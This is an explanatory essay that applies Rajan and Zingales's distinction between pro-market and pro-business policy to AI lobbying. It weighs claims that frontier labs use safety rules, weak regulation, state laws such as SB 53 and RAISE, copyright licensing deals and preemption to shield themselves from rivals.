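# Pro-market or pro-business: Rajan and Zingales's distinction applied to AI lobbying

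## What Rajan and Zingales argued, and how ProMarket took it up

A pro-market policy favours open entry and competition under rules that apply to every firm, whoever gains or loses. A pro-business policy favours the profits or position of existing firms, even where that weakens competition. Political speech often conflates the two because both seem opposed to government control. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, two finance economists at the University of Chicago, argued in 2003 that established firms are often enemies of competitive markets, so anyone who defends markets will regularly have to oppose business. Their argument is now relevant to AI policy, because the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lobby over the rules for those models. Some critics say that safety rules shield these large labs from rivals, while others say that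 weak rules and public support shield them.

Rajan and Zingales first set out their argument in *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists* (2003), a book for general readers. It appeared when many people blamed financial markets for a recent stock-market bust and a run of corporate scandals. Rajan became chief economist of the International Monetary Fund later that year.

### Why markets lack defenders

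*Don't Blame the System*, Chicago Booth's account of the book, retells its main example. A woman in a Bangladeshi village needs 22 cents to buy material for making stools. She has no better lender, so she borrows from a middleman, who makes her sell the stools back to him at a price he sets. She earns two cents for the day. Rajan and Zingales blame the absence of a market, though others might call this exploitation and blame capitalism. If she could borrow elsewhere, the middleman would lose his power over her, so he has a strong reason to keep other lenders out of the village.

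The middleman is an incumbent, a firm already established in a market. A rival lender would be an entrant, a firm trying to enter a market or one that has just entered. Incumbents have customers, capital and connections, and open competition puts all three at risk. Finance matters most in the book because a newcomer who can borrow on the strength of a good idea can enter almost any other industry. Manufacturers as well as bankers may therefore prefer a financial system in which lenders lend mainly to people they know.

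Wanting to block competition is not enough to win a political fight, but incumbents also have the advantage of being few. The people who would gain from competition are many and scattered, and nobody makes a large profit by defending it. Suppose a rule brings five firms $20 million a year each and costs twenty million customers $6 each. The customers lose more in total than the firms gain, yet each firm will gladly pay for a lobbyist, while hardly any customer will write a letter. Potential entrants are even less able to lobby, since many of them do not exist yet.

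In The Globalist's *Can Capitalism Be Saved?* (2003), a set of excerpts from the book, Rajan and Zingales write that markets face threats from incumbents who want to keep their position and from people who have lost out and want the rules changed. The danger grows in a recession, when incumbents can turn the losers' anger into support for protection. Rajan and Zingales think capitalism is more likely to lose its political support than to destroy itself economically, as Marx expected it to.

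Rajan calls this behaviour by incumbents "a general tendency, not an ironclad law" in a text published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In a favourable review of *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists*, the policy writer Brink Lindsey picks out the main exceptions: incumbents come to support open finance when new technology creates new markets, or when foreign competition arrives and the old sources of money no longer suffice. An established firm's support for a reform therefore does not prove that the reform is bad.

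### Rules that let newcomers in

Rajan and Zingales do not take this as an argument for laissez-faire, the view that government should leave markets alone. Chicago Booth reports their example of an airline market in which no authority enforces safety standards. Passengers would be reluctant to fly with a new airline and would stay with the names they knew, which would protect the incumbents. But a rule that let an airline carry passengers only after five years of profitable flying would also protect them, because no new airline could ever qualify. Competition needs enough regulation for people to trust a newcomer, but not so much that the newcomer cannot start. Rajan and Zingales call this the Goldilocks position. They think it is unstable because incumbents can gain by pushing for either too little regulation or too much.

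Rajan and Zingales propose four remedies. The first is to move productive assets to people who use them well, partly by taxing property more and income less. An owner who runs a factory badly earns little and so pays little income tax, but he owes property tax regardless, which gives him a reason to sell. A tax on inherited control of companies would serve the same purpose. The second is to open borders to goods and capital, so that domestic firms face foreign rivals and bad domestic rules show up as lost business. The third is a safety net that protects people but lets firms fail. It would centre on education and health care, so that workers who lose their jobs do not become the incumbents' allies. The fourth is public awareness of what faulty regulation costs. Their later summary, *Making Capitalism Work for Everyone* (2006), kept the first three as policy aims.

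Gary Galles, an economist at Pepperdine University, agrees with Rajan and Zingales about the problem but rejects much of their solution. In *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists*, a 2019 article published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), he asks how a country whose incumbents own most of the property and dominate its politics could ever pass heavier taxes on property and inheritance. That is a fair objection to the tax proposals. The research behind their book gives a better answer on open borders, because incumbents do not fully control how open a country is.

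### A century of financial markets

*The Great Reversals*, which Rajan and Zingales circulated in 2001 and published in 2003, set out to explain why some rich countries have large financial markets and others do not. A leading explanation at the time held that legal origin mattered because countries with English common law protect small investors better than countries with a French-style civil code, and so develop bigger stock markets. But a country's legal origin does not change, so if it were the main cause, the ranking of countries should stay fairly steady over time.

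To check, they collected four measures for developed countries across the twentieth century: bank deposits relative to GDP, new share issues relative to investment, the value of the stock market relative to GDP, and the number of listed companies per million people. By most of these measures countries were more financially developed in 1913 than in 1980. The ranking moved too, as the value of the stock market relative to GDP shows for France and the United States:

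| Year | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 1980 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 1999 | 1.17 | 1.52 |

France had the same civil code throughout. The Depression and the Second World War explain part of the fall, but the hardest-hit economies recovered within a decade or two, while financial markets did not recover until the late 1980s. There was no such delay after the First World War.

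Rajan and Zingales proposed that opposition from incumbents was the missing cause. When goods and capital both cross borders freely, domestic incumbents face foreign competition whatever they do about local finance, so they gain less by opposing its development. When borders close, they can block it at little risk. The timing fits, since cross-border capital flows were large at the start and end of the twentieth century but very small from the 1930s to the 1970s.

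Rajan and Zingales recognised that open trade might not cause financial development, since the incumbents who favour open trade may simply be the ones who favour open finance. To address this, they used only the part of a country's trade that politics does not decide. A small country close to its trading partners will trade a lot whatever its lobbies want, and the economists Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer had built a measure of this "natural" openness, based largely on distance. Countries with more of it had more developed finance both early and late in the century, after allowing for demand. The link was weaker or absent in the decades when capital hardly moved.

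The answer works better for trade than for capital. Rajan and Zingales had no comparable measure for capital flows, so they used the worldwide level, which changed along with much else between the 1930s and the 1970s. They also grant that their ratios are crude proxies. Their data cover openness and the size of markets but not lobbying, so its role is inferred. The study makes it hard to believe that fixed national traits explain financial development. It supports the incumbent theory but doesn't show how much of the reversal incumbents caused.

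### Where the slogan comes from

The idea is much older than the book. The magazine Comment traces it to Adam Smith. Smith wanted to abolish trade restrictions and monopoly grants that enriched a privileged few, and he advised treating any law that merchants proposed with "the most suspicious attention".

Zingales seems to have added the terms "pro-market" and "pro-business" on his own, some years after 2003. The excerpts in The Globalist and the account from Chicago Booth cover incumbents, access and competition, but contain neither term. He uses and defines the pair in *Capitalism After the Crisis* (2009), an essay in *National Affairs*. He writes that most lobbying is pro-business, in that it promotes the interests of existing businesses, and that a pro-market agenda conflicts with it because open competition makes established firms prove themselves again and again. He concludes, "True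 capitalism lacks a strong lobby."

Zingales was writing just after the US government had rescued large banks. The 2003 book was mostly about why market institutions spread so slowly around the world, but now he was worried about America. The five largest US banks held 9 percent of the country's deposits in 1984 and close to 40 percent by the end of 2008. He thought the political effect of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 was more important than its economic effect. Before the act, commercial banks, investment banks and insurers were separate businesses that wanted different things from Congress, so their lobbying partly cancelled out. The act let them combine, which aligned their interests.

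The essay also explains why the distinction came more easily to Americans. In European countries with strong Marxist parties, supporters of markets and of business had to unite against nationalisation, and when the threat faded, the business side was left representing the free-market cause. The United States had little Marxism and an early antitrust movement, which Zingales describes as pro-market but sometimes anti-business.

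The Mercatus Center's review, *Luigi Zingales, A Capitalism For the People*, describes Zingales's 2012 book as an expansion of his essay from three years earlier. University of Chicago Magazine's *On the merits* quotes him calling the book's proposals "promarket, not probusiness". They include an end to all government subsidies, fuller disclosure of data by business and government, and more support for whistle-blowers. He accuses the main teachers' union, as well as companies, of cronyism.

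He gave his plainest definition that year in a radio interview, Marketplace's *The shift from pro-market to pro-business*. He said that everybody wants a free market when trying to enter an industry, and wants to close the door once inside. He called the wish to close the door natural and healthy so long as a firm pursues it through normal competition, but it becomes a problem when the firm pursues it through politics. By this definition, a company that keeps its lead by making a better product is not a problem.

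### Stigler's theory and the centre that carries his name

George Stigler, an earlier Chicago economist, had supplied much of the political reasoning in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry may seek regulation for its own benefit, whereas the older view was that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. The state can subsidise a firm, keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products and fix prices, and the firm can do few of these things alone. Politicians need votes and money in return for such favours. A compact industry can provide both, while members of the public each have too little at stake to follow the issue. Stigler therefore expected regulation to usually serve the regulated industry.

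This is usually called regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators towards an industry's interest and away from the public's. It does not require corruption. In the interview *We desperately need more of the ordoliberal tradition*, Zingales (2022) says that regulators are not evil and that ordinary incentives draw them towards the companies they deal with. He also applies the theory to his fellow economists, since a company can make them dependent on it by choosing who sees its data.

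Zingales disagrees with the many readers of Stigler who conclude that the cure is less regulation. "We cannot live in a world of laissez-faire," he says in the same interview, because of the concentrations of power that would follow. The word "ordoliberal" in the interview's title refers to a German school of economists who wanted the state to keep markets competitive, partly to stop private power from turning into political power.

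In 2015 Zingales took over the Stigler Center for the Study of the Economy and the State, a research centre at Chicago's business school, which gave him an institution for this programme. The podcast Economics for Inclusive Prosperity introduced him as refocusing the centre on regulatory capture and how special interests distort capitalism. He says he set out to revive the debate about antitrust.

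ProMarket is the Center's online publication, and its name is half of the slogan. A note beneath Rajan (2019), a book extract on the site, gives ProMarket's purpose as "discussing how competition tends to be subverted by special interests" and states that posts represent their writers' opinions. So ProMarket has no house position, and its contributors reach opposite conclusions about AI. Zingales is one of these contributors. His author page, *Luigi Zingales*, lists his support for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and his 2026 attack on the Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic.

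### The test of open entry

A policy is pro-market if it keeps entry open and pro-business if it protects particular firms. To tell which it is, one has to ask how it affects the chances of a firm that is not yet in the market. Knowing who lobbied for the policy helps show where to look, but it is not enough to classify the policy. The amount of regulation is not enough either, as the airline case showed.

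The test also leaves out political power, which Zingales cares about. A rule that fails the test in one market can still help competition in another by limiting political power. For much of American history, states barred out-of-state banks, and sometimes banks from elsewhere in the same state, from opening branches. These rules blocked entry, and Zingales calls them crazy from a purely economic point of view. But he credits them with keeping banks small and politically weak, which helped a lively securities market grow.

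Most cases are easier, including a remedy for social media that Zingales favours. Facebook both carries what its users post and selects what each user sees. Zingales would separate the two jobs so that other companies could offer competing selections over the same network. Because the network would remain a monopoly, a regulator would have to set the price of access to it. This is heavy regulation and Facebook would lose by it, but it is pro-market because companies that are now shut out could compete for Facebook's users on equal terms.

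President George W. Bush's tariffs on imported steel, officially meant to save American jobs, are the reverse case. They kept foreign producers from competing on price, which protected a known set of domestic firms. Chicago Booth reports that the United States had 190,000 workers making steel and 9 million in jobs that used it. Domestic steel prices rose relative to those abroad, and some manufacturers threatened to move their factories out of the country. Rajan and Zingales judged that the tariffs put far more jobs at risk than they saved, and that most of the benefit went to the owners and top managers of struggling steel firms.

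## The case that rules backed by large labs keep rivals out

A regulatory moat is a rule that protects incumbents because compliance costs entrants relatively more. The usual comparison is with American aviation, where a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, once controlled entry to the airline business. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, says the board approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. Critics of AI safety rules fear that the large labs will obtain similar protection.

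### From Altman's licence to the charges against Anthropic

The suspicion goes back to May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency to license the development of large-scale AI models, and tests that models would have to pass before release. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for the free-market economics site Econlib, saw this as an attempt to create barriers to entry. Few firms can raise the capital to train a leading model, and in their view a licence would stop nearly all the others. Their criticism is strong because a licence requires permission in advance, so whoever issues it can keep a newcomer out altogether. Rajan and Zingales's five-year rule for new airlines would have had the same effect.

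By 2026 Anthropic had become a main target of the charge that large labs back rules to keep rivals out. In June of that year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the federal government should be able to block frontier models (the most capable ones) if they fail independent safety tests. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, criticizes the proposal in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that only rich companies could pay for such tests, and that Anthropic has the staff to follow complicated compliance rules while a ten-person start-up does not. He compares the proposal to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generic copies. His claim that only rich companies could pay depends on the cost of testing, but he gives no figures for it.

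An exemption for small firms does not answer Miller's point about open-source models. Many small firms build on models that anyone can download because they cannot afford to train their own. If the government blocked such a model, even exempt firms would lose what they build on and might have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Whether the block was still justified would depend on how dangerous the model was, which Miller does not discuss.

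Another commentary in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of endorsing new liability and disclosure laws to keep others from following it into the market. It quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, who said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because it implies that industry took over rules somebody else had made. He calls big business the father of these rules, which is close to Stigler's theory. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

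### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule can protect incumbents even if the people campaigning for it don't intend it to. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that benefited from or supported American laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they removed the legal competition for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere.

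In R Street's account, campaigners influence which dangers get attention by meeting repeatedly with lawmakers who know little about AI. Lawmakers then need technical help to write the rules, and the companies that build the models are best placed to give it. Such a company can suggest definitions that shift compliance costs onto other firms. The campaign also helps the company politically, because supporting a safety rule looks less selfish than asking for protection from rivals.

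R Street thinks large labs back these rules because they face strong competition. It reports that the lead in AI has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. That pressure gives firms a reason to seek the state's help. R Street's argument is similar to Rajan and Zingales's, though it does not use the terms pro-market and pro-business.

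This explains how capture could happen but is not evidence that it has, and R Street does not identify a clause in any enacted law that costs a small developer more than a large one. Its remedy is also questionable. Insurers, voluntary standard-setters and other private bodies would compete to vouch for the safety of models. R Street mentions credit-rating agencies as a precedent, but before the 2008 crisis those agencies took fees from issuers of mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. If customers did not trust the private certifiers, they would probably stay with the AI companies they already knew, as Rajan and Zingales expected airline passengers to do with airlines.

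### A worked example

This barrier to rivals depends on fixed costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule costs every AI developer, whatever its size, $2 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork. Compliance would take 0.02 percent of revenue at a lab that brings in $10 billion a year and 20 percent at a start-up that brings in $10 million. The lab might support the rule even if it did nothing for safety, because having fewer rivals would be worth more to it than the $2 million.

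Now suppose that the rule exempts firms with revenue below $500 million:

| Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 million | 20% | 0 |

The start-up now pays nothing, and its larger rivals pay at most 0.4 percent of their revenue. The rule still protects large labs only at the threshold, where a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the whole $2 million cost at once. That is a nuisance, but too small to keep a firm out. The problem would be more serious if compliance cost $50 million a year, which is 10 percent of revenue for a firm at the threshold and 0.5 percent for the $10 billion lab.

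### What California and New York require

California and New York both chose an exemption like this. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. That figure includes affiliated companies, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by using a small subsidiary. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from using their own models internally.

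A developer that trains on the same scale but earns less has lighter duties. It must publish a short report with each new model, covering such facts as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A start-up that adapts someone else's model using modest computing power appears to fall outside the law, because the definition depends on the computing power that the developer itself uses or intends to use. Miller's ten-person company would therefore normally have no duties under SB 53.

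New York's RAISE Act now has the same two thresholds, as the text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined large developers by computing power, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The amendment used revenue instead and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

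The change matters for entry because a new lab with wealthy investors may buy a great deal of computing power before it has many customers. A definition based on computing power could impose the full duties on such a lab, while one based on revenue spares it. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports a claim by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, that OpenAI watered down New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. If he is right, an incumbent's lobbying led to a law that is easier on well-funded entrants as well as on itself, which the moat theory would not predict.

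One part of the RAISE Act does resemble Altman's licence. From January 2027, a large developer may operate a frontier model in New York only if it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers details such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and the developer does not have to pass a test. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, a trivial sum for a large developer.

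Critics have better grounds to worry about future changes, because a firm that is exempt today may not stay exempt. California's legislature said in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass further laws. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements on its own.

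### OpenAI and the Illinois audits

Illinois has gone further than either state. In July 2026 Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check that they comply with the rules on safety plans. The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and that only five senators voted against it.

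OpenAI's support is weak evidence that it wants to keep rivals out. It can easily afford audits, but only firms that earn more than $500 million a year have to buy them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, gave Politico a different explanation. With Congress deadlocked, he wants large states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, a plan he calls "reverse federalism". One set of rules is cheaper to follow than several, and Politico notes that these laws would give OpenAI a stable legal framework with little new liability. OpenAI can gain from that without keeping anyone out. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a version without audits and was pleasantly surprised when it didn't, though the company has often lobbied against such rules elsewhere.

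The audits could still hinder a company that is just becoming large. After 2028, it will have 90 days from when it qualifies until the audit duty applies, and it may struggle to find an auditor with the right expertise. An earlier draft of SB 53 delayed a similar requirement until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors in Illinois would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reports. A lab that already has a large compliance staff can handle that uncertainty more easily.

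### When incumbents gain from a useful rule

A rule that benefits the large labs may still be a good rule. Capture involves a loss to the public, so showing that a lab profits is not enough to prove it. Expensive tests might drive some developers out and still be worth having if they prevented a serious accident. The test of open entry would count the lost competition but not the prevented accident. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues include safety among the goals that capture could hinder, so a company can also capture a rule by weakening it.

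The harm done by rules that keep rivals out depends partly on how easily rivals could otherwise enter. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the market for general-purpose models is competitive and likely to stay so. A natural monopoly exists where one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two. AI seems to fit this description because training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs very little.

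Goldstein and Salib reply that a rival does not have to match the leader's spending. A model's capability rises with computing power along a power law, so each further gain requires multiplying the computing power used. A developer that stops slightly short of the frontier avoids most of the cost, and better algorithms soon make the same level of capability even cheaper. Goldstein and Salib put the delay at about six months, citing DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also doubt that data from a larger user base gives a company a lasting advantage, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and learns from the attempts that succeed.

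If Goldstein and Salib are right, customers have alternatives and the labs have little natural protection from competitors. But that gives the labs more to gain from legal protection, which supports R Street's account of their motive. Many of the fast followers also release models that anyone can download. A disclosure law leaves them free to do so, but a federal power to block models might not, so the argument is more reassuring about the state laws than about Amodei's proposal. Goldstein and Salib were answering calls for price controls and public alternatives, and did not set out to defend safety rules. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, an organisation concerned with AI risk.

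### The copyright dispute in ProMarket

Goldstein and Salib leave aside the market for training data, where incumbents might use private contracts to keep rivals out. US copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and AI companies rely on this defence in dozens of lawsuits over the works they used for training. In such cases, courts consider whether the copying harms the market for the original. They increasingly count lost licence fees as harm if a market for licences exists or is developing.

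Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor (2025), two law professors writing in ProMarket, point out that AI companies are creating the market for licensed content themselves. Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times for content, and AI companies often sign such deals with owners who have not sued. Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect what they call anticompetitive acquiescence, in which a firm accepts a cost it could have avoided because the cost will hurt its rivals more. OpenAI and a few others trained their early models without paying, but once judges see an established licensing market, a start-up will have to pay from the outset or go to court with a weaker defence. Something similar happened in music streaming, where incumbents paid an arguably duplicative royalty for almost a decade before Congress made it compulsory.

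They concede that a company may sign a deal just to reduce its legal uncertainty, so a deal may harm competition even if the company doesn't intend it to. They want courts to check settlements for harm to outsiders and to give licensing deals little weight when deciding what is fair use. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, and such rulings would help both.

Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a precedent burdens a small company only if somebody sues it. A lawsuit over training data costs roughly the same whether the defendant is a giant or a four-person start-up, but the start-up is likely to go bankrupt before it pays damages. Suing a start-up also makes a publisher look like a bully. Jing finds that the main plaintiffs have sued almost only well-funded companies. Patent litigation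 shows a similar pattern. One study found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's cash holdings roughly doubles its odds of being sued.

Jing's argument works best for firms that stay small, because an entrant that begins to threaten the incumbents will have enough money to be worth suing. Her own list of defendants includes Midjourney, Suno and Udio, which are much younger than Google or Microsoft. Investors can foresee such lawsuits when they decide whether to fund a start-up. Jing answers that if investors know copyright owners rarely sue poor companies, the risk should deter them less than the theory assumes, but she does not measure how much it deters them. She also accepts that small firms could become targets if copyright owners form collective bodies that can bring standard claims cheaply.

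Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, worries more about the cost of making the deals. Negotiating and auditing a large content agreement takes specialised staff and capital, so small developers face the same fixed-cost problem as the start-up in the worked example. He proposes a blanket licence that would let any qualified developer train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee, with larger firms paying more of the total. Kristelia García, in the same ProMarket symposium, also favours compulsory licences. Peukert belongs to two collecting societies, the kind of organisation that might distribute the fees.

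None of these ProMarket authors uses the terms pro-market and pro-business, but Peukert's licence would meet the test of open entry if the fee were low enough. Like Zingales's proposal for Facebook, it depends on a regulated price of access. Peukert and Jing both warn that exclusive contracts can lock every other developer out of an archive, however courts rule on fair use. A standard licence would prevent that, but if the regulator set the fee too high, entrants would pay a lot for material that a fair use ruling might have let them use for free.

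## The case that weak rules and public support favour the large labs

A company can also use politics to keep a rule weak or to get public help that its rivals do not. Critics who see this as the main danger in AI object to light regulation, public support for chosen firms, and preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

Weak rules might protect incumbents. In Rajan and Zingales's airline example, passengers avoid new airlines if no authority checks safety. A hospital choosing between a famous lab and a start-up might likewise avoid the start-up if nobody had checked either. But weak rules can also raise the profits of every AI developer, new or old, at the public's expense, which may be bad policy without keeping new companies out of the market.

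### A game between governments and firms

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two law scholars and a computer scientist, explained in ProMarket in 2025 how light rules can come about. They used a game-theory model in which the players take turns and each considers what the others will do next. The journal article *AI regulation* sets out the model more fully.

The government moves first and decides whether to regulate. It may decline because the harm looks small or because enforcement would cost too much. If it does regulate, it usually starts with conduct within its own borders, where it has courts and police.

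Firms then either comply or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter ones while still selling to customers in the first country. Carmakers find this hard because officials can seize cars at the border, but digital firms find it easier. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and showed the results to readers in Europe, where copyright law did not apply to the American scanning.

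Next, the government either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, sometimes by extending its law abroad. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the 2018 CLOUD Act, which makes US companies hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. Finally, a firm that can neither evade a rule nor bear the burden of complying may leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China.

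When a government tolerates evasion, some firms comply while others escape, and Lancieri and colleagues note that this distorts competition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs every developer 30 percent of its revenue in a country, while moving the regulated work abroad costs a flat $10 million a year:

| Yearly revenue in the country | Cost of complying | Cost of moving |
|---|---|---|
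| $100 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| $10 million | $3 million | $10 million |

The larger developer moves and loses 10 percent of its revenue. The smaller one cannot afford to move, so it complies and loses 30 percent. If the government applied the rule to every model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it, both would lose 30 percent. Weak enforcement can therefore favour incumbents even when the rule treats all firms alike.

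### Where capture enters the game

In the journal article, capture arises once several countries are involved. The larger developer in the example saves $20 million by moving, and it can share some of that with the host country through jobs and taxes. The host then has a reason to keep its rules light, while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Their ProMarket piece also lists capture as a reason a government might not regulate at home. This explanation fits the United States better, since the large American labs do not need a foreign host.

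Companies can also appeal to governments' fear of falling behind other countries in AI. According to the article, US technology companies did this in 2024 to press California's governor into vetoing an AI safety bill.

Lancieri and colleagues conclude that US policy has moved decisively towards the industry's commercial interests. They point to President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the Biden administration's AI safety measures, and to a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Worldwide, they expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation. They fear most that companies will play governments off against each other until little regulation is left.

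Their evidence for capture in the United States is mostly that policy matches what the industry wants. A government that sincerely thought regulation would slow useful technology might have made the same choices, and their model allows for that. They compare business interests with national or public ones, and do not use the terms pro-market and pro-business. One of their examples of capture is Mistral, a French start-up that partly succeeded in getting weaker rules from the European Union. Mistral was an entrant facing much larger American rivals, so its success may have helped competition even if it left the public somewhat less protected.

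The article's case about incumbents is stronger on data. Language and fashions change, so developers have to keep renewing their training data. Companies that already collect such data through their other businesses have a significant advantage. Weak privacy rules could enlarge that advantage by letting those companies train on whatever their users produce, though Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data gives a lasting lead.

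### What studies of capture have found

Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence causing a policy that goes against the public interest. Under this definition, failed lobbying is not capture, and neither is a bad policy that officials adopted on their own.

They interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, asking what captured AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to bring it about. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, a company might tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. In 13 interviews, experts named advocacy, such as private meetings and social events.

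Most of the experts feared that capture would bring weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that regulatory moats were a concern. One said that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, which is no longer true. The other said that a legal barrier hardly matters when a training run costs a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer described how a large company might write its existing practices into law, so that only its rivals had to spend more.

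These interviews record what experts believed in early 2024, when most of them did not think US policy was captured. The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible methods of influence, which may have affected the answers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the results leave out the companies' own account of their motives.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for capture in news coverage. It lists 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, and threats to withdraw investment. Two researchers each read the same 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. After settling their disagreements, they counted 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

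The count depends heavily on which articles the team read. Twenty-five were articles the team had collected because they concerned capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around major AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the second. The two readers also often disagreed. Before discussion, they marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35.

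Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects policy. They also count breaches of existing privacy, copyright and antitrust law as mechanisms of capture, but a company that breaks a rule has not necessarily influenced it. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as support for their view that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

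### Preemption

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California, New York and Illinois enacted AI safety laws after that vote. In a later executive order, the president told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation, but a president cannot repeal a state law.

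Preemption has a pro-market defence. If fifty states each passed a law that cost a developer $100,000 a year to follow, the total would be $5 million a year, which is half the revenue of a $10 million start-up and 0.05 percent of the revenue of a $10 billion lab. A single national rule could remove most of the start-up's disadvantage.

This defence is weak for the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose heavier duties already exclude developers with revenue below $500 million. Overriding those laws would mainly relieve the large labs, which are entrants' biggest rivals. It would not create a new barrier to entrants, but the public would lose the protection unless Congress replaced it. The defence is stronger for state laws that also cover small firms.

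### Who spends on lobbying and elections

Federal disclosures show what companies spend on lobbying each quarter. The first-quarter figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's second-quarter figure is the two companies' combined $3.17 million minus Anthropic's spending.

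| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.36 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | about $1.2 million |

In the second quarter, Microsoft spent $2.69 million on lobbying and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $1.25 million. Meta again led the big technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined that quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. POGO's totals are higher than the company figures above, so the two sets are not comparable.

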